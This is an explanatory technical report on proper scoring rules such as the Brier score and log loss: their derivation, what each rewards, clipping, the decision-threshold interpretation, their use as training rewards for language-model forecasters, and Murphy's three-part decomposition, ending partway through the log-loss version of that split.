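# Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score and log loss: what they reward and why they are not sufficient for safety assessment

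## What is a scoring rule, and what makes one proper?

A scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts. It takes the probability someone stated for an event and the outcome, and returns a number. Meteorologists use scoring rules to check rain forecasts, forecasting websites use them to rank their members, and AI developers use them to test models and sometimes to train them. The two most widely used are the Brier score and log loss. Both are *proper*, which means, roughly, that a forecaster who wants a good score can do no better than stating the probability they actually believe.

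Such a formula is needed because nobody can observe a probability directly. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the day stays dry. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since it gave a dry day a 30% chance. Rain would not have proved it right either, because a rival who said 95% could have pointed to the same rain. We can observe only the stated probability and whether the event happened, so a grade has to be based on those two things alone.

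### The two formulas

Write p for the stated probability of the event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a single forecast, with ln for the natural logarithm:

- Brier score = (p − y)²
- Log loss = −ln p if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

For a forecast of 80%, the Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Log loss for the same forecast is −ln 0.8 = 0.223 if the event happens and −ln 0.2 = 1.609 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts. A perfect score is zero under both rules. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while log loss has no upper limit, so log loss can penalise confident mistakes much more heavily.

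In this report, lower scores are better, but the literature uses both conventions. In the standard mathematical treatment, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a score is a reward, so higher is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, report that most of the more recent literature treats lower scores as better. They add that a score of this kind should really be called a loss function, but that it is too late to change the name.

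### Expected score and propriety

A forecaster chooses p before knowing the outcome, so what matters to them is the *expected score*: the average of the two possible scores, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. If they believe the probability is q and state p, then

expected score = q × (score if it happens) + (1 − q) × (score if it does not).

A scoring rule is proper if stating p = q always gives the lowest expected score. It is *strictly proper* if no other statement does as well. Meteorologists call any departure from the forecaster's belief *hedging*, whether bolder or more timid, and under a proper rule hedging never lowers the expected score.

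For the Brier score the proof takes one line. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster has no control over q(1 − q), because p does not appear in it. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. So a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if they say 70%, 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25 if they say 90%, and 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30 if they say 100%. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, adopts the Brier score for this reason instead of ranking agents by trading profit, which an agent can raise by betting large sums on near-certain events without forecasting any better.

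Log loss is also proper. Its expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = q, the only point where its slope is zero. The forecaster who believes 70% expects a loss of 0.611 for reporting 70% and 0.765 for reporting 90%. Reporting 100% gives an infinite expected loss, because they think there is a 30% chance that the outcome they ruled out will happen.

The Brier score and log loss are two of infinitely many strictly proper rules, and the same kind of graph describes them all. It plots an honest forecaster's expected score against the probability q that they believe. For the Brier score, this curve is an arch, q(1 − q), which rises from zero at q = 0 to 0.25 at q = 0.5 and falls back to zero at q = 1. A stated probability p has two possible scores, one for each outcome, so its expected score plotted against q is a straight line. This line is tangent to the arch at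 p and lies above it everywhere else, and the gap is the expected penalty for stating p instead of q. For example, a forecaster who believes 70% but states 90% has an expected score of 0.25, the height of the tangent at q = 0.7, while the arch there is only 0.21 high.

Any smooth arch with no straight stretches produces a strictly proper rule this way. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, an elementary introduction, MacKay (2025) credits the construction to the statistician Leonard Savage. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under mild technical conditions, every proper rule comes from such a curve.

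### Rules that reward something else

The squaring in the Brier score matters because without it the score becomes the absolute error, which is improper. The absolute error is the distance between the probability and the outcome, so an 80% forecast scores 0.2 if the event happens and 0.8 if it does not, and lower is better. For a forecaster who believes 70%, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while saying 100% gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. The forecaster therefore does better by claiming a certainty they do not have. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) shows that the best forecast under this rule is 100% for any belief above one half and 0% for any belief below it, while at exactly one half every forecast has the same expected score.

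Cubing the distance distorts forecasts in the opposite direction. The same forecaster then minimises their expected score by saying about 60%, which gives an expected score of 0.110, compared with 0.122 for the honest answer. Among powers of the distance, only the square gives forecasters their best expected score for reporting what they believe, although Norton (2017) observes in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* that one might expect almost any penalty that grows with the error to work equally well.

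Accuracy has a different defect. It is the share of forecasts that turn out right when any forecast above 50% counts as a "yes" and any below as a "no". A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects to be wrong 30% of the time whether they say 51%, 70% or 99%. Gneiting and Raftery class accuracy as proper because no other forecast has a higher expected score than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper because some other forecasts do equally well. In the picture, the arch becomes two straight sides, and every forecast on the same side of 50% shares one line. An accuracy figure therefore can't show whether a system's 99% means anything different from its 51%.

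The table gives the expected score, under each rule, of a forecaster who believes 70%.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log loss | Absolute error | Share wrong (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.632 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The choice of score matters in practice when the score is a training target. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes the standard reward for training language models to reason, which is 1 if the answer matches the correct one and 0 if not, regardless of the model's confidence. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which is about models that attach probabilities to their decisions, predicts that this kind of training will produce overconfidence.

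Suppose a model picks between two answers at random, in line with its own probabilities, and the first answer is right 70% of the time. If the model gives that answer probability p, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is one minus the expected absolute error. The expected reward is 0.58 at p = 70% and 0.70 at p = 100%, so it favors overconfidence. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a remedy, which is to subtract from the reward the probability that the model gave to the answer it picked. Training on the adjusted reward then pushes the model, on average, in the direction that lowers its Brier score.

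### Where the two scores came from

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau complained that the grading systems of the day tempted forecasters into "playing the system", because working out which forecast would score well was often easier than working out the weather. In an example that Norton retells from a 1951 paper by Brier and a colleague, a forecaster must name a single temperature. The best choice depends on the grading, even when the weather is the same. It is the most probable temperature if the bureau counts exact hits, the median if it uses the mean absolute error, and the mean if it uses the root-mean-square error.

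Brier proposed asking forecasters for probabilities and scoring them by their squared distance from the outcome. He wrote that a forecaster who used only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would soon find that "he is fooling nobody but himself". Forecasters at the bureau had by then tried the score for several months on six-hour rain forecasts. Some objected at first, which he attributed partly to misunderstanding and partly to their dismay at how seldom anyone could predict rain with much confidence.

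His formula differs from the modern one, which still causes confusion. It adds up the squared distances for every weather class, however many there are. With two classes, rain and no rain, each miss therefore counts twice. An 80% forecast followed by rain scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08, double the 0.04 above, and the worst possible score is 2. In Brier's example, rain fell on three of ten occasions. The ten forecasts scored 0.19, while forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. In the modern yes-or-no form, those scores are 0.095 and 0.21.

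Both versions are still used. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) uses the sum over classes, while *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which grades language models on forecasts of real events, averages over an event's outcomes. Doubling a score does not affect whether it is proper, and Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, attributes the difference to tradition and taste. But a 0.19 in one publication may not be equivalent to a 0.19 in another, because the two may use different versions.

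The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the logarithmic score at a Royal Statistical Society conference in Cambridge in September 1951. His published lecture, *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), offers a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and mentions a connection with information theory. Sources differ on who first had the general idea of propriety. Gneiting and Raftery trace it back at least to Good and believe that Winkler and Murphy coined the word "proper" in 1968. Waghmare and Ziegel attribute the first clear statement to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, the designer of the programming language Lisp.

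Both scores are still in use. Among the large public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses Good's log score. Weather researchers often report both, as *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) does.

### Honest forecasts and safe ones

The q in these calculations is the forecaster's belief. Jolliffe and Stephenson warn against calling it the true probability, since two forecasters can hold different values of q for the same event and both be honest. A proper rule removes the incentive to misreport a belief but does not make the belief correct. Suppose the forecaster who believes 70% is dealing with events that happen 40% of the time. They expect a Brier score of 0.21 but will average 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.33. The error shows up in the score only after enough outcomes have come in.

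Forecasts are *calibrated* when each stated probability matches how often the event happens. For example, of all the cases given 10%, one in ten turns out to be a yes. Brier also checked the calibration of a series of 85 rain forecasts and found that it rained in only half of the cases to which the forecaster had given 80% or more. He concluded that the forecaster should adjust his probability scale.

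Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A rain forecaster who always gives the *base rate*, the share of all days on which it rains, is calibrated even if they cannot predict which days will be wet. Calibration can also hold on average but fail for a *subgroup*, a set of cases that share a known feature, such as patients over eighty or flights in winter.

A *safety assessment* here means a judgement of whether people can rely on a system's probabilities where an error does serious harm. For example, a hospital program might estimate each patient's chance of cardiac arrest in the next day so that nurses know whom to watch. A proper score gives the program's developers no reason to distort those estimates, and it allows a fair comparison with a rival program on the same patients. But the assessor has to decide whether nurses can safely watch a patient less closely when the estimate is 1%. That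 depends on how often patients with a 1% estimate go on to arrest, which patients they are, and how much harm a missed case does. The developers' average score combines the results for these patients with the results for everyone else in the hospital.

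## What do the Brier score and log loss each reward?

Both scores reward honesty, but they can penalize the same mistake very differently. Suppose the hospital program gives a group of patients a 0.1% chance of cardiac arrest, and 1% of them have one. The error barely changes the program's Brier score but makes its log loss noticeably worse. The difference comes from the shape of the arch described above, which plots an honest forecaster's expected score against their belief. That shape determines every score a proper rule can give.

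### Every proper rule comes from an arch

Write H(q) for the height of the arch at q, and H′(q) for its slope there. To turn an arch into a scoring rule, draw the tangent at each probability p that a forecaster might state. The height of that tangent at the right-hand edge of the graph, where q = 1, is the score if the event happens. Its height at the left-hand edge, where q = 0, is the score if it does not:

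- Score if the event happens = H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p)
- Score if it does not = H(p) − pH′(p)

The Brier arch, q(1 − q), has a height of 0.16 and a slope of −0.6 at q = 0.8. Its tangent there reaches 0.16 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.04 at q = 1 and 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64 at q = 0. These are the Brier scores of an 80% forecast when the event happens and when it doesn't. The arch for log loss is the entropy, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). At q = 0.8 it has a height of 0.500 and a slope of −1.386, so the same calculation gives log losses of 0.223 and 1.609.

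As the previous section showed, a forecaster who believes q but states p has an expected loss equal to the height at q of the arch's tangent at p. That tangent is never below the arch, whose height at q is the expected loss from stating q. Stating q therefore minimizes the forecaster's expected loss, so rules built this way are proper.

Conversely, every proper rule is a set of tangents to an arch. Under any scoring rule, each possible statement p has its own straight line. If a forecaster believes q and the rule is proper, the line for the honest statement is the lowest at q, or ties for lowest. The honest forecaster's curve is therefore the lower edge of all these lines. Every line lies on or above both ends of any chord between two points on that edge, so it lies on or above the whole chord, and so does the edge. A curve that never falls below its own chords is an arch. The line for p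 touches the arch at q = p and never crosses below it, so it is a tangent.

If higher scores are better, the arch becomes a bowl, which is a convex function. This is why researchers say that every proper rule comes from a convex function. Savage called his 1971 version of the theorem "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery's rigorous version allows an infinite penalty only when the forecaster gave zero probability to what happened. This exception is necessary for log loss because its arch is vertical at both ends.

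### What a wrong probability costs

So far q has been the forecaster's belief, but the same geometry works if we replace q with r, the rate at which the event really happens among such cases. A forecaster who states r has a long-run average score equal to the height of the arch at r, and one who states p has an average equal to the height of p's tangent at r. The gap between the two is the *excess score* of the statement p, also called the divergence. It measures how much stating p instead of r worsens the average score, even if the forecaster sincerely believed p.

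For the Brier score, the rearrangement in the previous section gives an average of r(1 − r) + (p − r)², so the excess is

(r − p)².

For log loss, subtracting the best possible average from the actual one gives

r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)).

This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

The Brier excess depends only on the gap in percentage points between the stated probability and the true risk. Stating 0.1% for a risk of 1% adds 0.009² = 0.000081 to the expected score, the same as stating 50.9% for a risk of 50%. In a thousand patients, either error puts the program's predicted number of arrests off by nine, with one predicted instead of ten at 1% risk and 509 instead of 500 at 50% risk.

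Under log loss, the error on the 1% patients adds about 0.0141 to the expected penalty, about 87 times the 0.00016 added by the error on the 50% patients. Log loss and the Brier score use different scales, so the sizes of these penalties can be compared only within one rule. The error on the 1% patients raises the average log loss for that group by a quarter over the 0.056 that a perfect forecaster would get, whereas it raises the average Brier score by less than 1% over the perfect forecaster's 0.0099.

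| True risk | Stated probability | Excess Brier score | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.9% | 0.000081 | 0.00016 |
| 1% | 1.9% | 0.000081 | 0.0026 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.000098 | 0.0362 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |

The last row shows how little the Brier score can penalise understating a small risk. A program that states 0% for a 1% risk scores only 0.0001 worse per forecast, on average, than one that states 1%. Because 0% is the lowest possible forecast, understating a risk r can never worsen the expected Brier score by more than r².

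For small errors, the excess log loss is roughly (r − p)²/(2r(1 − r)). The divisor is 0.5 at a risk of 50% and about 0.02 at 1%, so a small error of a given size adds about 25 times as much log loss at 1% as at 50%. The ratio of 87 is larger because understating a risk tenfold is too large an error for this approximation.

Log loss also penalises understatement and overstatement differently. Stating 1% for a risk of 10% raises the expected loss by 0.144, while stating 10% for a risk of 1% raises it by 0.071. Either error raises the expected Brier score by 0.0081. Gneiting and Raftery cite a result by Savage implying that, for yes-or-no events, only the Brier score and rescaled versions of it have this symmetry. An assessor who thinks it worse to understate a danger than to overstate it by the same amount may find the symmetry a drawback.

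Because of these differences, the two rules can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better. For example, suppose half the patients have a 1% risk and half have a 50% risk, and program A states 0.1% and 50% while program B states 1% and 53%. A has a much lower average excess Brier score (0.00004, against 0.00045 for B), but B has a much lower average excess log loss (0.0009, against 0.0070 for A). These are long-run averages, so more data would not resolve the disagreement. Waghmare and Ziegel note more generally that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and they conclude that evaluators have to choose the rule to suit the application.

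### False certainty and clipping

Log loss becomes infinite when a forecaster gives 0% to something that then happens. One such case among a million forecasts makes the average infinite. This severity is arguably justified, because someone who takes a 0% forecast at face value has no reason to prepare for the event. But an infinite average is useless for comparing two models, and the zero may only be the result of rounding.

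Developers therefore often *clip* the probabilities before scoring them. With a floor of 0.1%, for example, they score anything below 0.1% as 0.1%, and anything above 99.9% as 99.9%. The worst possible loss on one forecast is then −ln 0.001 = 6.9. With a floor of one in a million, it is 13.8. The choice of floor can affect a published average. In a test of 1,000 forecasts, one completely confident forecast that turns out wrong adds 0.0069 to the average with the higher floor and 0.0138 with the lower one.

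Clipping also changes what the score rewards. With a floor of 0.1%, stating either zero or 0.1% for a 1% risk adds an average of 0.0141 to the log loss, compared with stating 1%. A forecaster who believes the risk is one in a million has the same expected score whether they say so, say zero or say one in a thousand. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that clipping turns a strictly proper rule into one that is only proper. An honest forecast still gets the best expected score, but if it is below the floor, every other forecast below the floor ties with it. The clipped score therefore can't show whether a system can tell a remote risk from a negligible one when both are below the floor. Checking that would take a great many outcomes even without clipping.

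### Scores as averages over decisions

The excess score measures the penalty for an error in points. One interpretation of these points is that a proper score adds up the losses of many people who act on the same forecast.

Suppose each person has a *decision threshold* c and acts when the stated probability is above it. A nurse with a threshold of 10% checks every patient whose stated risk is higher than that. Let a false alarm have a loss of c and a miss a loss of 1 − c. These losses make c the right threshold because, when the risk is exactly c, the expected loss from acting, (1 − c) × c, equals the expected loss from not acting, c × (1 − c). For the nurse, a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

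If the forecast is 80% and the event happens, everyone with a threshold below 80% acted correctly and loses nothing. Everyone with a threshold above 80% failed to act and loses 1 − c. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average loss is the area under 1 − c between 0.8 and 1, which is a triangle with an area of ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. If the event does not happen, everyone with a threshold below 80% raised a false alarm and loses c, so the average loss is ½ × 0.8² = 0.32.

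The Brier scores of this forecast are 0.04 and 0.64, double the average losses. When thresholds are evenly spread, the average loss for any forecast p is (1 − p)²/2 if the event happens and p²/2 if it doesn't, so the Brier score is always twice the average loss.

Some papers leave out the factor of 2. Flores and colleagues state the result without it in their main text, although the proof in their appendix ends with it. In *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011), the average loss equals the Brier score with no correction, because the cost scale already contains the 2. The factor doesn't change which model ranks higher. But on the cost scale used here, reading a Brier score of 0.10 as the average loss per decision overstates the loss by a factor of two, or by a factor of four if the score is Brier's original sum over both outcomes.

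Log loss adds up the same losses with a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) on each threshold. When the event happens, the weight cancels the 1 − c cost of a miss and leaves 1/c. The area under 1/c between 0.8 and 1 is −ln 0.8 = 0.223, which is the log loss of the 0.8 forecast with no factor of 2 needed. When the event does not happen, the weight cancels the c cost of a false alarm and leaves 1/(1 − c). The area under that curve between 0 and 0.8 is −ln 0.2 = 1.609.

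This weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, 101 at 1% and 1,001 at 0.1%. The thresholds between 0.1% and 1% together carry about as much weight as those between 50% and 91%, whereas under the Brier score they carry about a forty-fifth as much. Flores and colleagues say log loss gives more weight to rare but high-consequence decisions, where a person acts on a small probability because a miss would be much worse than a false alarm.

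The 87-fold difference follows from these weights. When a program forecasts 0.1% for a risk of 1%, the error affects only the decisions of people whose thresholds lie between those two numbers. They should have acted and did not, so a person with threshold c has an expected loss r − c higher than necessary. Adding this up over thresholds from the forecast p to the risk r gives (r − p)²/2, which is half the excess Brier score. When the program forecasts 50.9% for a risk of 50%, the error affects people with thresholds between 50% and 50.9%. That band is equally wide, so the Brier penalty is the same, but log loss gives far more weight to the band near zero.

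Shuford, Albert and Massengill wanted to grade students who attach probabilities to their answers, so that a student at any level of knowledge does best by reporting their real degree of belief (*Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, 1966). Flores and colleagues credit them with first writing proper scores as sums of this kind, and credit Schervish with seeing that each term is the loss from a decision. Schervish proved that a single method of comparison includes both proper scoring rules and simple two-way decisions as special cases (*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, 1989).

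The philosopher Ben Levinstein uses the theorem to explain why proper scores matter. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) considers a person who believes there is a 30% chance of rain but does not yet know whether they will have to decide about an umbrella, a drive or a bet. They can value the belief by averaging its usefulness over the decisions they might face, and under natural assumptions the result is a proper score. Which proper score results depends on the decisions they expect, so on this view neither the Brier score nor log loss is the correct measure of accuracy in general. Someone who reports a Brier score is, in effect, assuming that a decision threshold between 1% and 2% is exactly as likely as one between 50% and 51%. Few users of a cardiac-arrest program have thresholds spread that evenly, so some evaluators prefer *net benefit*, which is calculated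 at one chosen threshold, or scores limited to a plausible range of thresholds.

The account also assumes that people trust the stated probabilities. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two models with Brier scores of 0.33 and 0.24. If users act whenever the stated probability passes a threshold set by their costs, the model with the lower Brier score serves them better, with an average loss of 0.231 against 0.328. If users instead look only at how the model ranks the cases, and flag a share of them that depends on the costs, the other model does better, with an average loss of 0.188 against 0.248, because it ranks cases well despite its poor probabilities. A proper score measures the harm to people who trust the probabilities, which is usually the relevant harm when a system gives nurses a percentage.

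### Five proper rules as training rewards

The threshold account also gives a way to construct new proper scoring rules, by choosing how much weight each threshold gets. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used two such rules, along with the Brier score, log loss and the older spherical score, to train a language model. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software produced the questions. The other two are the forecasting researchers Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock.

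One of the two weighted rules, Beta(8,8), puts most of its weight around 50%. The other, Beta(2,8), favours low thresholds, but its weight peaks at 12.5% and at 1% is smaller than the Brier score's uniform weight, so it does not emphasise rare disasters. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). All five rules are strictly proper, so a model with unlimited data and training would end up with the same forecasts under each.

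Real training stops well short of that point, and until then the scoring rule affects which corrections are largest. For each question, the model in this experiment wrote eight answers, and training made the answers that scored better than the group's average more likely. Suppose two of the answers are 1% and 10% and the event happens. Under the Brier score, the 10% answer is better by 0.170, about twice the margin of 59% over 50%. Under log loss, it is better by about 14 times that margin. Training with log loss therefore gives relatively more weight to correcting low probabilities for events that happen. Turtel and colleagues limited this effect by clipping probabilities at 0.1% and 99.9%.

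They started each time from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and trained it on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether a candidate would win a runoff. They then tested it on 965 questions held back from training, with five forecasts per question. Of these questions, 28.5% resolved as yes. The table gives the Brier score and the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which is the average gap between stated probability and event frequency when forecasts are sorted into ten bins. Lower is better for both.

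The last three columns split the improvement over the untrained model into three parts, each given as a percentage of that model's Brier score. *Bias* is a tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low overall. *Information* is variation in the forecasts that correlates with the outcomes, and *noise* is variation that does not. A positive figure means training improved the forecasts in that respect. The parts are estimates from a statistical model, so they don't add up exactly to the observed improvement.

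| Training reward | Brier score | ECE | Gain from less bias | Gain from more information | Gain from less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 |
| Brier score | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 |
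| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | – | – | – |

Training with each of the five rewards improved the Brier score by more than chance would explain. Training on the Brier score and training on log loss improved it by almost the same amount, an estimated total of about 10% each, but the first made the forecasts more informative while the second made them steadier. Beta(8,8) left the model nearly as badly calibrated as before. This fits the threshold account, because the rule gives almost no weight to thresholds near 0 or 1 and so hardly penalises errors there. However, a single training run cannot establish the cause.

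The main comparison has only one run, or *seed*, per reward, and chance differences between runs can be as large as the gaps in the table. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds each for log loss and the Brier score, the order reversed, with an average Brier score of 0.1651 after training on log loss and 0.1662 after training on the Brier score itself. The three models trained on the Brier score ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a much wider spread than the 0.0005 gap between the two rewards in the main comparison. Log loss still gave better calibration on average, with an ECE of 0.0426 against 0.0655, although one of its three runs had an ECE of 0.0632. The models in the main comparison also used different amounts of computation, as the one trained on Beta(8,8) wrote answers about seven times as long as the one trained on the spherical score.

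The contrast between information and noise did persist across the repeated runs. Turtel and colleagues suggest that steadier forecasts may be better when people act on each one directly, and more informative forecasts may be better when people use them to set priorities. In the hospital, a nurse responding to a single patient's percentage would benefit more from steadier forecasts, while a team deciding which patients to see first would benefit more from informative ones.

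## What are the three parts of a Brier score?

A poor Brier score can have several causes. The forecaster's percentages may not match how often the event happens, or the forecaster may be unable to tell risky cases from safe ones. The events may also be close to a coin toss, so that even a good forecaster scores badly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate these causes by splitting the score into three terms:

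Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Turtel and colleagues needed a statistical model to estimate bias, information and noise, but calculating Murphy's terms requires only the forecasts and the outcomes. Murphy's terms add up exactly to the Brier score if the forecaster uses a limited set of percentages. Much of the literature calls the first term *reliability*, which is confusing because a larger value means the forecaster is less reliable.

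### Deriving the split

We first sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability, with all the 10% forecasts in one group, all the 20% forecasts in another, and so on. For group k, p_k is the stated probability, r_k is the share of the group's cases in which the event happened, and w_k is the group's share of all forecasts. The base rate is b.

Every forecast in a group is the same, so the formula from the previous section gives the group's average score as (p_k − r_k)² + r_k(1 − r_k). Averaging over the groups, with Σ for the sum over all of them, gives

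Brier score = Σ w_k (p_k − r_k)² + Σ w_k r_k(1 − r_k).

The first sum is the *miscalibration term*. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) credits this two-part version to Sanders, ten years before Murphy.

The second sum is the score the forecaster would have had by stating r_k in every group. To split it further, note that the r_k average to b, so the sum equals b − Σ w_k r_k². For the same reason, the average squared distance of the r_k from the base rate, Σ w_k (r_k − b)², equals Σ w_k r_k² − b². Adding these two expressions cancels the squares of r_k and leaves b − b², which is b(1 − b). The second sum is therefore b(1 − b) − Σ w_k (r_k − b)², and the whole score is

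Brier score = Σ w_k (p_k − r_k)² − Σ w_k (r_k − b)² + b(1 − b).

The middle term is the *resolution* and the last is the *uncertainty term*.

### A worked example

Suppose someone forecasts rain on 1,000 days, using only two percentages. Rain falls on 400 of the days, so the base rate is 40%.

| Stated probability | Days | Rainy days | Share with rain | Squared gap from stated probability | Squared gap from base rate |
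|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 100 | 20% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 500 | 300 | 60% | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Each group has half the days, so the miscalibration term is 0.01 and the resolution is 0.04. The uncertainty term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21.

Scoring the days one by one gives the same answer. In the first group, the 100 rainy days score 0.81 each and the 400 dry days score 0.01 each, which makes 81 + 4 = 85. In the second group, the 300 rainy days score 0.09 each and the 200 dry days score 0.49 each, which makes 27 + 98 = 125. The total is 210, or 0.21 per day.

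*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2017) explains the terms in a third way, by showing that each is a score or a difference between two scores. If each forecast is replaced with the frequency observed when it was given, 10% becomes 20% and 70% becomes 60%. These *recalibrated* forecasts score 0.20, while forecasting the base rate of 40% every day scores 0.24. The miscalibration term is how much worse the original forecasts score than the recalibrated ones, 0.21 − 0.20 = 0.01. The resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the base rate, 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04.

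### Who can change each part

The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate, so the forecaster has no influence on it. It is the height of the Brier arch at the base rate, which is largest when the event happens half the time. Whoever picks the cases controls the term. For example, the same rain forecaster would have a different uncertainty term in a desert, because the base rate of rain is different there.

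Miscalibration is the easiest part to fix. Anyone with a record of past forecasts can do the relabelling, even without knowing anything about the weather, but the fix works only while new days resemble the old ones. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert write that such a correction is always possible in principle but cannot improve resolution.

Better resolution requires better information, such as data from a new satellite or a better model of the atmosphere. Relabelling the groups of days can't improve it, because resolution depends on how the forecaster sorts the days, not on the percentage attached to each group. Suppose the forecaster got the labels backwards, saying 60% on the days with a 20% chance of rain and 20% on the days with a 60% chance. The resolution would still be 0.04, but the miscalibration term would rise to 0.4² = 0.16. The score would then be 0.36, far worse than the 0.24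 from always forecasting the base rate. So high resolution alone doesn't mean that people can use the forecasts without recalibrating them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes resolution as the variance of the forecasts after recalibration.

In the example, resolution exceeds miscalibration by 0.03, so the forecaster's Brier score is 0.03 lower than the score from always forecasting the base rate. A skill score expresses this improvement as a share of the base-rate forecast's score. The recalibrated forecasts still score 0.20, partly because rain is hard to predict and partly because of *grouping loss*, the penalty for giving the same probability to days whose true risks differ. Murphy's decomposition doesn't separate these two causes.

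Machine-learning papers often use only the two-part version. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, call the parts *calibration loss* and *refinement loss*. Refinement loss is uncertainty minus resolution, which is 0.20 here. It falls as resolution rises, so lower is better. According to the survey, refinement loss has also been called resolution, so readers need to check the formula before comparing published figures.

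### The reliability diagram

A *reliability diagram* plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. Forecasts that match the frequencies lie on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. The rain forecaster's 10% forecasts are above the diagonal because it rained 20% of the time, and the 70% forecasts are below it because it rained 60% of the time. A line through these two points is flatter than the diagonal, which is the typical pattern of overconfidence, in which low forecasts are too low and high ones too high.

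Each point is 10 percentage points from the diagonal and 20 from a horizontal line drawn at the base rate of 40%. Averaging the squared distances, weighted by the number of days, gives a miscalibration term of 0.01 from the diagonal and a resolution of 0.04 from the horizontal line. The diagram also shows the direction of each error, which squaring removes from the miscalibration term. The forecasts understated the risk at points above the diagonal and overstated it at points below.

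Forecasters compared their stated percentages with observed frequencies long before Brier. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into bands of ten percentage points. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40–49% band, and it also fell somewhat more often than forecast in most of the other bands.

The diagram can mislead when each point is placed at the middle of its band, as some authors do, instead of at the average forecast within it. Silva Filho and colleagues give an extreme example with two bands and eight cases. A model forecasts 0% for four cases, and the event happens in one of them. It forecasts 100% for the other four, and the event happens in three. Plotted at the middle of the bands, the points are at 25% and 75%, exactly on the diagonal, so the model looks perfectly calibrated even though the event happened in a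 quarter of the cases where it forecast 0%.

### The same split for log loss

Every proper score splits in the same way. DeGroot and Fienberg proved this for yes-or-no events in the early 1980s, and Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the proof to events with any finite number of outcomes. As in the previous section, H is the height of the arch, and d(p, r) is the excess score of stating p when the true rate is r. Group k's average score is H(r_k) + d(p_k, r_k).

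A forecaster who always states the base rate scores H(b) overall and H(r_k) + d(b, r_k) in group k. Averaging over the groups, Σ w_k H(r_k) must therefore equal H(b) − Σ w_k d(b, r_k). Substituting this gives

score = Σ w_k d(p_k, r_k) − Σ w_k d(b, r_k) + H(b).

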